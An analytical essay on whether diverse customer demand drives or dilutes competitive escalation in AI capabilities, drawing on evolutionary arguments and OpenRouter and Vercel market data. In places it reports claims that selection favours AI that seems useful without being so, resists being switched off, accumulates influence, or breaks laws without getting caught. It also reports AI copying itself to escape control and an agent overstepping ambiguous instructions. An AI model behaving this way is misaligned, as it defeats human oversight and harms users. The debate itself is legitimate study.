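# Does varied customer demand weaken or focus competitive pressure on AI capabilities?

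## What would it take for customers to drive an escalation in AI capabilities?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose models and charge very different customers for access. A software firm wants working code, a hospital may want a cautious summary of a patient's notes, and a game studio may want a character who insults the player. Nearly everyone wants a low price. A buyer's objective is what they want from an AI system, including price and speed.

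Some writers on AI risk hold that competition for these customers acts on AI much as natural selection acts on living things. The comparison is old. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted the supremacy of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. A narrower question is whether customers can cause an escalation, in which AI keeps improving in one direction because each competitor's gain raises the standard the others must meet. Game-playing programs that train against themselves escalate in this way, but it is less clear that a market can when its buyers want different things.

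### How selection works in a market for AI

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they descend from (inheritance), and some variants must spread faster than others because of how they differ (differential success). These conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI with little change.

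Variation is easy to find. Developers keep releasing new versions of their models, customers adapt a model by training it further on their own examples or by writing a prompt with standing instructions, and other firms build products on top. Inheritance is harder to establish because models have no offspring. Hendrycks considers resemblance enough, and developers produce it by editing an earlier version or by training a new model from scratch with the design, data and training environments that worked last time. Firms also copy one another. Users left Internet Explorer for Google's Chrome, and Microsoft then built its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Boudry and Friederich give this mixing of lineages as one reason why natural selection applies less well to technology. Copying also lets firms build on one another's improvements.

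In a market, differential success depends on commercial fitness, which is how much a trait raises the chance that people buy a system, keep using it and build on it. The system need not be a whole model. *DarwinX*, a method for improving AI agents, leaves the model unchanged and runs selection over a population of "harnesses", the prompts, tools and control flow around it. A variant survives only if it solves more tasks than earlier variants and still solves the ones they could. Each test has an automatic checker that determines whether a variant has solved it.

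An equation by the geneticist George Price, on which Hendrycks rests the three conditions, helps to show where customers come in. Let z be a trait, say a model's score on a coding test, and let w be the model's success relative to the average, so that w averages 1. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive when customers shift towards higher-scoring models. Its sign gives the direction of the pressure, and its size gives the strength. The remaining term averages the changes in score, Δz, between each model and its successor. For example, two models have equal numbers of users, and one scores 50 and the other 60. If users move to the stronger model until it has 60 per cent of them, w is 0.8 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger, and the average score rises from 55 to 56. If equal numbers switch in each direction,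 some choosing the weaker model because it is cheaper, the covariance is zero and the average stays at 55. But if both developers expect demand for better code and release successors that score five points higher, the average rises by five even if no customer switches. Much of customers' influence on AI probably works this way, because developers must decide what to train well before anyone can buy it.

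### Self-play and its missing counterpart

AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, shows escalation in its simplest form. Given only the rules of chess, it played against itself millions of times an hour and learned which moves won. According to Hendrycks, it began beating typical human players after two hours, and soon afterwards could easily have beaten Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion in 1997. In this kind of training, called self-play, the program's only objective is to win, and its opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself, so the opponent improves whenever the program does. The result is an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard challenges that competitors create for one another by improving.

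The AI market has no such built-in arrangement. An insurer that wants claims sorted does not receive harder claims because a developer has released a better model. Releases come weeks or months apart, and buyers judge them on price, speed and tone as well as ability. The insurer's standard of comparison does rise, however, so a model that won the contract in spring can lose it in autumn without getting worse.

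Some customers also have opponents of their own. A bank that defends its network against attackers who use AI needs more from its supplier each time the attackers improve, and a trading firm needs more each time its rivals do. Hendrycks emphasizes buyers in this position, arguing that corporations and governments adopt the most effective agents they can get to beat their rivals, and that those who hold back lose. Where that is true, the escalation starts among customers, who then demand better AI from developers.

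### Two arguments about varied demand

The dilution argument starts from the contrast with self-play:

1. Escalation requires selection that keeps favouring the same trait, as winning does in self-play.
2. Buyers of AI want different and sometimes opposed things.
3. Opposed demands cancel, and demands that merely differ scatter the developers' efforts.
4. Therefore varied demand cannot drive an escalation in capabilities, and the more it varies the weaker the pressure.

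The concentration argument accepts that buyers differ and draws the opposite conclusion:

1. General ability, and instrumental skills such as planning or gathering information, help with almost any objective a buyer might have.
2. Buyers who disagree about everything else therefore agree in favouring these abilities. This is the shared component of their objectives.
3. When many demands combine, the disagreements cancel and the shared component adds up.
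4. Therefore varied demand still pushes developers towards general capability, and may do so more steadily than any single buyer would.

Both arguments rely on customers' differing demands cancelling out. They reach different conclusions because they disagree about whether substantial pressure remains afterwards, which is an empirical question about buyers and AI systems.

Both arguments also combine three separate questions: how strong the pressure is, whether it has a consistent direction, and whether rivals' gains keep raising the standard each must meet. Pressure can have some of these properties without the others. Dog breeders exerted very strong pressure with no common direction, and produced breeds as different as the greyhound and the pug. A rule that any model sold to hospitals must keep patients' records private would exert strong pressure in one direction, but once every model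 complied, nobody would gain by going further and the standard would stop rising. Two small firms in a minor market might keep outdoing each other for years even though the pressure is weak, because hardly any money is at stake.

Variety among buyers affects the direction of the pressure on a developer. It does not show that the pressure is weak, since a law firm and a game studio may each press very hard for what they want. A shared component in buyers' demands gives the pressure a direction, but an escalation also requires buyers to compare models with one another instead of with a fixed standard, to be able to switch, and to keep gaining from improvement when a model can already do the job. If buyers stop caring once a model is good enough, competition turns to price.

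### Customers as breeders

Hendrycks argues that products in demand spread, suppliers improve them to keep selling, and competitors imitate them. He expects this process to produce certain traits repeatedly, as evolution produced eyes in separate branches of animal life. These traits include being useful to the user, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence and resources. He also expects firms whose agents have weaker constraints to outcompete more scrupulous firms, because an agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it.

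His historical evidence is the shift from Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could read, to learned systems such as AlphaZero, which play better and which nobody fully understands. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it is weak support for the rest of the list, which he illustrates with a story he calls hypothetical.

His view of varied demand fits neither argument neatly. He writes that customers with different tasks will produce a wide range of AI systems, and he cites Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which more variation means faster adaptation. On that reading, varied demand would speed up adaptation. But the theorem concerns variation in fitness. Ten models that each suit a different tenth of the market may all be equally successful, in which case the theorem predicts no adaptation.

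Boudry and Friederich grant Hendrycks that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, and they write that the main selective pressure in those markets comes from what consumers prefer. They object that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures because almost nothing else succeeds there. Domestication, which they define by human control over reproduction, meets the same three conditions but has produced meek and obedient dogs as well as fighting dogs. In domesticated evolution, they write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". AI systems are so far in the domesticated state, since people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 and GPT-4 did not bring it about by outcompeting other models in the wild.

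Boudry and Friederich use aviation to address whether a ruthless market could undo this. Airlines competed on their safety records, and flying became steadily safer. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation and better engineering, so the case does not isolate the effect of customers' choices. Demand in aviation also has an unusually large shared component, because all passengers want to avoid a crash.

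Boudry and Friederich come closest to the dilution argument when they discuss AI's wide range of uses. They argue that so many applications will bring a "panoply of selection pressures", all from selectors with some foresight, and they see no reason why these should add up to selfishness. Their objection is to the idea that AI will develop a selfish drive. On capability they lean the other way, reporting a wide expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. In Hendrycks's account, then, customers push towards performance and some dangerous traits come with it, while in Boudry and Friederich's, customers push towards whatever they like, which evidently includes performance. Boudry and Friederich also accept that a domesticated system may be unsafe, as with weapons that an army selects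 for lethality.

### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (abstract reproduced by The Living Library), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria of success and decide which systems get copied. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria, an open environment determines what spreads, and people gradually lose control. Tierra, a contained digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem, and parasites have evolved there. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) welcomed the distinction but objected that regulators cannot use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

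Paying customers who choose among a few companies' models look like breeders. The comparison fits less well when anyone may download, alter and pass on a model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the process is then closer to ecology than to breeding, because so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions survive and spread. They add that selection acts at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack, so later stages can bring back traits the developer removed.

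Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection still occurs when many selectors have idiosyncratic tastes. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from separate decisions by thousands of people, with no central programme. He argues that diverse criteria make AI less likely to converge on one type, just as dog lineages went in many directions. This is the closest the exchange comes to the dilution argument, but it holds only for traits on which breeders disagree. Shepherds and lapdog owners wanted very different animals, but both had reason to keep the ones that tolerated people, and tameness became common to nearly all breeds.

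Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which would narrow the cognitive gap that makes human control possible. People bred farm animals, by contrast, for superficial traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which had no bearing on whether humans stayed in control. If this forecast is right, the many selectors will push in the same direction, as in the concentration argument, but the three offer no measurements of demand for cognitive capacity. Boudry does not contest the direction, but he denies that a wish to dominate comes with the ability. He points out that developers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far surpass any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

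Boudry condensed this essay into a letter to PNAS, in which he said the trio overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to precaution and to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, which could let them escape the breeder's control. They also maintain that breeding itself can go wrong, because evaluators will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation) and may miss rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between utility and controllability makes this worse. If more useful systems are harder to control, customers who pay for usefulness select against controllability without intending to.

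In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that we will probably see only the surface of AI systems, but he answers that breeders managed for millennia without any idea of genetics. Yet he and Friederich also report that potato varieties often turned poisonous when breeders unknowingly reactivated a dormant gene. AI customers are in much the same position. They can reward an answer that looks right or a program that runs, but whatever they cannot observe will change only if it happens to be linked to something they can, or if a developer decides to work on it anyway.

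## How much do buyers of AI differ in what they want?

Much of the public evidence on what buyers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can rent hundreds of models from competing companies. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these figures for 2025 with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

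OpenRouter's figures cover almost every model firms can rent, but they are mostly totals. Its customers are largely young firms that build apps. Azure's records show what each firm used each day from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably older and larger, but the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a 2026 version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It uses only OpenRouter's data and reports the same patterns in prices, turnover and variety.

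The economists compare models' ability using the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. On their scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.08, GPT-4 scores 0.24, and the best model of December 2025 scores above 0.7. They warn that equal gains on the index may not be equally useful to a buyer.

### Different uses, different models

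OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests into twelve categories. In late 2025 programming accounted for nearly half of the tokens, and role-play (conversation with invented characters) and technology accounted for about 15 per cent each. No model led in every category, though Google's models led in just over half. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's Claude models until Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

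Buyers also chose models of very different ability. In the month to 6 December 2025, the average score of the models in use was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues say that much weaker models dominate translation and role-play, while programming relies on models close to the frontier (the most capable available). Even so, the average for programming was well below the top score. Across all uses, nine tokens in ten went to models scoring about 0.6 or less.

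Prices varied even more. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization, which tries to move a website up the search results, but only $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers pay more where the stakes are high, but the legal price doesn't fit this well, since a mistake in a contract can cost far more than a poor search ranking.

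Much of this variety is between tasks. Demirer and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. Suppose that translators all use one model, programmers all use another, and the two groups buy equal amounts. The index is then 10,000 within each group but only 5,000 for the whole market. OpenRouter shows a milder version of this pattern. The index is close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, but clearly lower for the platform as a whole. People with the same kind of task therefore tend to use the same few models. However, the index is based on shares of tokens, not customers, so one busy app could dominate a small category.

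Model choice also varies somewhat within tasks. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) compared apps that used OpenRouter in April 2025. Users of two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models heavily. Two apps for chatting with characters differed more from each other. SillyTavern's traffic went mainly to DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc's went mainly to Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Meta's Llama, which suggests a preference for speed and low cost.

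Most translators who pick a weaker model would presumably accept a stronger one at the same price and speed, so the category figures mainly show how much extra each kind of buyer will pay for ability. Buyers' tastes show more clearly when they reject a model that is cheaper and scores better on tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent, yet Claude had more demand. Fradkin suggests that programmers may value qualities that the tests miss, or may stay because of the brand or because their tools work well with Claude. Google was also restricting access to Gemini for part of this period, which makes the comparison weaker evidence of buyers' tastes.

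### Do buyers switch?

The turnover on OpenRouter suggests that many buyers compare models and move to better ones, as an escalation requires. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60 per cent of the traffic, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them had come out by February. The leading company changed as well. Anthropic reached half of all tokens early in the year, Google passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI took a large share from both after August. Programmers and lawyers adopted new versions quickly, while people working on trivia and marketing often stayed with older ones.

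Demirer and colleagues looked at the twenty days before and after several releases to see where each new model's users came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival companies' models hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet displaced 3.7 in the same way, though many customers kept using the older version. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

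Other releases did not visibly take usage from existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, grew without a matching decline in other models. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by subsidies and free access in Roo Code, while Claude 4 Sonnet's usage continued on its earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these models expanded the market.

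That conclusion is less certain because the whole market was growing very fast. Fradkin reports that OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April. A new model could take work that would otherwise have gone to a rival even if the rival's usage kept rising. The comparison also assumes that nothing else important happened in the same weeks, such as a large app joining the platform. Whether customers leave one model or newcomers choose another makes little difference to selection, since a model that grows more slowly than the market loses market share either way.

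Customers who use several models can easily move work between them, but sources differ on how common such customers are. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) find in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models and that 70 per cent of accounts use at least two providers. The cloud company Vercel runs a similar service, and its *AI Gateway production index* reports an average of more than thirty models for high-volume workloads. Much of the gap is probably because OpenRouter and Vercel attract people who want to mix models, while Azure offered a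 narrower choice.

It is harder to measure how strongly buyers respond to price, because better models usually cost more and also sell more. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They relate each host's daily tokens to its price, adjusting for speed, delay and maximum prompt length. Their preferred estimate is an elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a 1 per cent lower price is associated with about 1.1 per cent more tokens.

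They use this result to question whether cheaper AI will soon raise total spending on it. Some of the business a host gains by cutting its price comes from other hosts, so demand across the whole market must respond less to price than demand for a single host does. The estimate provides little evidence about whether buyers would accept a less capable model to save money, because every host in the comparison sells the same model. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for some customers, partly on price, so the figure reflects the platform's decisions as well as the customers'.

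### Better models for the same money

The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Buyers could have kept that level of ability and paid almost nothing, but on average they did not. During 2025 the average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

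This is the best evidence in these data that buyers' demands have something in common. Buyers differed in their tasks and in how much ability they would pay for, but on average they moved to more capable models. Several things besides a wish for more ability could have contributed. Developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its partners, tend to keep a model's price fixed and to launch its successor at about the same price, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 Sonnet. A customer who moved to the next version therefore got a better model without deciding to pay for one. The average also combines all uses, so if programming's share of the tokens grew during the year, the median score would have risen even if no buyer had upgraded.

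Most buyers also chose models that scored some way below the best one. The median token came from a model that scored 0.44, close to the median of a little over 0.4 for models released in the second half of 2025.

Buyers also pay for more than ability. Open-weight models cost almost 90 per cent less than closed models with the same score on an ability index, yet closed models kept most of the traffic in 2025. The open-weight share rose from 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about privacy, reputation and customer support.

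### Tokens and dollars in 2026

The share of OpenRouter tokens going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell sharply in 2026. It was 64 per cent in the week of 20 January 2025, 62 per cent a year later and 23 per cent by the week of 20 July 2026. These are estimates from the platform's data by the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

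These models' weekly traffic grew from 4.6 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 13.2 trillion in July, but their share fell because all other models' traffic grew from about 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that US models' share of the platform's traffic fell from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent in a year. By mid-July, Chinese models processed 58 per cent of the tokens that American firms used there. Fortune gives a weekly total of more than 20 trillion tokens, far below Taboga's 58 trillion, so the shares are more reliable than the totals.

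Measured in dollars, the picture looks very different. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives both measures for the company's own service in June 2026:

| Part of Vercel's traffic | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Open-weight models | 29% | under 4% |
| Back-office agents | 5% | 14% |
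| Uses aimed at businesses | 46% | 60% |
| Uses aimed at consumers | 43% | 26% |

The rows overlap because a back-office agent may run on an Anthropic model. Four US laboratories received 95 per cent of spending. Anthropic received at least 72 per cent of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where Vercel considers mistakes most serious. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so the figures don't reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate.

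The dollar shares are probably the better guide for a developer deciding what to train next, because revenue pays for training. By that measure, customers in June still spent heavily on the most capable models. Token counts give more weight to cheap, repetitive work. Borri and colleagues find that requests in which a model uses an external tool grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Agents that use tools often send the same text back to the model many times, which raises the token count without adding a customer or a purpose. But token counts do show which models people build on, and that is also part of commercial fitness.

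The gap between open-weight models' share of tokens and their share of spending has begun to narrow. According to Vercel, these models accounted for 36 per cent of tokens in July and nearly 9 per cent of spending, more than double their share of spending in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that their share of tokens on the same service reached 62 per cent on 22 August.

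The steady average price of 2025 may not have lasted either. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as cheaper tokens gained share. OpenRouter takes a percentage of its customers' spending, so customers are probably paying less per token as well. On Vercel's service, by contrast, the average price rose almost 20 per cent in May 2026 and was flat in June, because more expensive frontier models offset the growth of cheap ones. Some buyers now seem to be taking the savings that buyers in 2025 mostly passed up. But a cheap model in 2026 can be far more capable than an expensive one in 2024, so lower spending does not show that buyers have stopped upgrading.

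### How much of the market do these figures cover?

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. They compare its roughly 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026 with a global total of 5 to 7 quadrillion, which they extrapolate from Google's disclosed figure for its own tokens. They caution that developers and other sophisticated users are probably over-represented on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues say that the market shares they report do not describe the global market.

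*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, calls the platform "a representative lens" on how people use AI models. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and the other two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invested in it, so both employers had reason to promote the platform. The paper's counts come from OpenRouter's own logs and are useful, but it offers little evidence that the platform's customers are typical beyond their number and geographical spread.

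*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, in which 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among those firms, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and 41 per cent in information technology. Workers used it mainly for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. The survey measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it, so a shop that drafts one advertisement a week counts the same as a software company whose agents run all night. Even so, programming looks much less dominant in this survey than on OpenRouter.

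OpenRouter's marketplace data largely leaves out consumers, because people who open ChatGPT or Claude directly do not go through it. OpenAI and Anthropic each study the users of their own products, which makes it hard to compare what people want from rival assistants. Vercel's figures offer a partial view through apps built for consumers. In June 2026 Google's models processed 57 per cent of the tokens in personal assistants and 54 per cent of those in education, but less than 2 per cent of those in coding agents. A month later Google's share of the personal-assistant tokens had fallen by more than half, and DeepSeek's had more than tripled. Such a rapid change suggests that app developers were switching suppliers to save money, possibly without their users noticing. In these apps, consumer demand reaches AI labs only through developers, who also consider their own costs.

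### Different demands and opposed demands

Nearly all of these data concern buyers who want different tasks done. One firm wants Korean subtitles, and another wants a program that reconciles its accounts. These demands compete for the developer's time and money, but they do not contradict one another. The firm that wants subtitles is no worse off if the model also gets better at accounting, as long as the price and speed stay the same.

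Buyers may also want the same qualities but weigh them differently. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored close to the best US models. Taboga notes that running it through a standard set of tests cost 3.4 times as much as running GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker Chinese model, and that it produced text at less than a fifth of the speed. A customer who chooses GLM-5.2 for a telephone helpline would still like a more capable model, but the extra ability is not worth making callers wait longer.

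Demands are opposed when buyers want contrary behaviour from a model on the same task, so a change that pleases one buyer makes the product worse for another. Taboga lists several traits on which demands can be opposed, including style, caution, initiative, explanation and willingness to make assumptions. An engineer who asks why a program crashed may want a one-line answer, while a student with the same question wants a patient explanation. A doctor who asks for a drug's maximum dose wants the number, but a company that offers a health app to the public may want its assistant to send anyone who asks to a pharmacist.

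The conflict is greater when a model acts on its own. If an instruction to tidy up a customer database is ambiguous, one manager might want the agent to make a sensible guess and finish, while another might want it to ask before deleting anything. Moonshot AI has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too proactive with ambiguous requests and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The second manager would consider this a serious fault, but the first might hardly notice it until the agent guessed wrong.

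Market data cannot show how common opposed demands are. OpenRouter labels a sample of about 0.25% of requests, using an automatic classifier that sorts them by topic from at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. Requests for brutal criticism of a short story and for gentle encouragement would probably get the same label. High concentration within a category doesn't show that buyers want the same thing either, because buyers with opposite tastes can use the same model and give it opposite instructions. An engineer can ask for short answers, and a careful manager can require approval before every deletion.

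Instructions work less well for changing behaviour that was trained into a model. Taboga mentions the censorship in some Chinese models. A newspaper that wants a frank answer on a censored subject may not get one, however it words the request. It then has to find another model or, if the weights are public, try to retrain this one.

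## When do conflicting demands cancel out, and when do they add up?

What a buyer rewards can be represented by an arrow, or vector. The arrow points towards the changes in a model that would win more of the buyer's money, and it is longer if the same amount of change wins more. The market's pull on developers is the sum of all its buyers' arrows. The dilution and concentration arguments are both about that sum, so it helps to work out a simple case.

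Suppose each buyer's pull has two parts. The shared part has length a and points in the same direction for every buyer. The individual part has length 1 and points in a random direction for each buyer, always at right angles to the shared part. A larger a means buyers agree more. The values of a below are illustrative because the market data don't provide a direct estimate.

### A hundred buyers

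If a is 0.3, each buyer's individual taste is more than three times as strong as what the buyer shares with the rest. By Pythagoras's theorem, one buyer's pull has length √(0.3² + 1²), or about 1.04, and lies about 73 degrees from the shared direction. Two buyers' pulls typically lie about 85 degrees apart, so someone who interviewed two buyers would conclude that they wanted almost unrelated things.

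The average pull of 100 such buyers still has a shared component of 0.3, because that component is the same for every buyer. The individual parts point in all directions and largely cancel. The sum of n random arrows of length 1 typically has a length of about √n, so 100 of them add up to a length of about 10, and their average has a length of about 0.1. The average pull therefore has a length of √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32, and lies only about 18 degrees from the shared direction.

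The average pull is less than a third as long as a single buyer's, as the dilution argument predicts, but it points much more nearly in the shared direction, as the concentration argument predicts. Each buyer's pull has a component of 0.3 in the shared direction, and so does the average, so all the lost length came from the individual parts. In this model, variety removes most of the pull towards what buyers want individually and leaves the pull towards what they have in common unchanged.

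The average matters when a developer divides a fixed research budget, but the total also matters because revenue pays for that budget. Together, the hundred buyers exert a total pull of 30 in the shared direction and about 10 in some other direction. With 10,000 buyers, the figures are 3,000 and about 100. The shared component outweighs the rest once there are more than 1/a² buyers, or only about 11 when a is 0.3.

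Even slight agreement would therefore set the direction of a large enough market. If a were 0.01, a million buyers would produce an average pull within six degrees of the shared direction. But that pull would be only a hundredth as strong as each buyer's individual taste, and a developer might earn far more by serving one group of customers well. The concentration argument needs a reasonably large shared component as well as many buyers.

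### No agreement, opposed camps and large customers

If a is zero, the average pull of 100 buyers has length 0.1, and its direction depends on those buyers' particular tastes. The average pull of another 100 buyers would probably be at a wide angle to the first, so a developer that followed demand would keep changing direction. The dilution argument describes this case, and its conclusion is correct here.

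Evenly matched opposing demands leave the shared component even clearer than random variety does. Suppose that 50 buyers want an agent to ask before it acts, 50 want it to go ahead, and both camps feel equally strongly. The individual parts of their demands cancel completely, so if a is 0.3, the average pull is exactly 0.3 and lies entirely along the shared direction. Even a 55 to 45 split, however, leaves a pull of 0.1 towards the larger camp. The camps only pull against each other if the developer has to choose one behaviour for everyone, and it doesn't have to if customers can set the agent's caution by instruction.

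A market also gives more weight to customers who spend more. If buyer i has weight wᵢ, the individual parts shrink as though there were N equal buyers, where

N = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 100 buyers who spend the same amount, this effective number, N, is 100. If one customer accounts for half of all spending and the other 99 split the rest equally, N falls to about 4. The average pull is then stronger, at 0.59, but it lies 59 degrees from the shared direction because it mostly reflects the large customer's own taste. N equals 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated for buyers instead of sellers.

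| Market | Length of average pull | Angle from shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, a = 0.3 | 1.04 | 73° |
| 100 equal buyers, a = 0.3 | 0.32 | 18° |
| 10,000 equal buyers, a = 0.3 | 0.30 | 2° |
| 100 equal buyers, a = 0 | 0.10 | no shared direction |
| 100 buyers in two equal opposed camps, a = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0° |
| 100 buyers, one with half the spending, a = 0.3 | 0.59 | 59° |

Shared tastes also reduce the effective number of buyers. If the hundred buyers come from ten industries, and buyers within each industry want the same thing, there are only ten independent tastes and the angle rises from 18 to about 47 degrees. A count of customers can therefore greatly overstate how varied a market is.

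Weighting buyers by spending can also change the shared component. Suppose half the buyers have an a of 0.5 and the other half have an a of 0.1. The average is 0.3 if every buyer counts equally, but if the first half does 80 per cent of the spending, the spending-weighted average is 0.42. Vercel's figures suggest something like this, since back-office agents account for a much larger share of spending than of tokens.

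Two assumptions in the model favour the concentration argument. First, it treats each buyer's pull as constant, but that pull weakens over time if buyers stop caring about improvements once a model is good enough. Second, it assumes that the pull buyers share is towards capability. Nearly every buyer also wants a lower price, so part of the shared pull is towards cheaper models, which may work against capability.

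### A rule that nobody may lose

The best mathematical case for dilution comes from many-objective optimization, the study of problems with more than three competing objectives. Its central idea is Pareto dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A candidate is Pareto optimal if no other candidate dominates it.

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) explain in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that dominance, where one candidate is better than another on every objective, quickly becomes rare as objectives are added. If two random candidates are compared on m independent objectives, ignoring ties, the first has an even chance of being better on each, so it is better on all of them with probability 1/2ᵐ. The second has the same chance of being better on all of them, so one of the two dominates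 the other with probability 2^(1−m). That is 50 per cent for two objectives and 1 in 512, or 0.2 per cent, for ten.

If each objective belongs to a different buyer, a developer that compared 100 random pairs of models would have about an 82 per cent chance of finding no pair in which one model was better for all ten buyers. Allmendinger and colleagues also tested the effect on artificial problems in which each candidate was a string of ten binary digits. With two objectives, fewer than 5 per cent of candidates were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With seven objectives about half were Pareto optimal, and with twenty more than 99 per cent were, so selection by dominance could rule out almost no candidates.

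This result depends heavily on the objectives being independent. Allmendinger and colleagues found small but noticeable departures from the formula in their own experiments, and they traced these to slight accidental correlations between objectives. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, study what happens when every pair of objectives has the same correlation, ρ. For normally distributed objectives, the probability that one given candidate wins on all m is the average value of

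Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))ᵐ

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x. When ρ is 0.5 the square root equals 1, and Φ(Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of its m-th power is then 1/(m+1). Either candidate may be the winner, so one dominates the other with probability 2/(m+1), which is 18 per cent for ten objectives.

With a correlation of 0.5, the first candidate's lead on each of the m objectives is the sum of a common advantage and a separate piece of luck of the same typical size. The candidate wins on every objective if its common advantage is larger than the worst of its m pieces of bad luck. The common advantage and the m pieces of bad luck are m + 1 equivalent random draws, so the chance that the common advantage is the largest is 1/(m+1).

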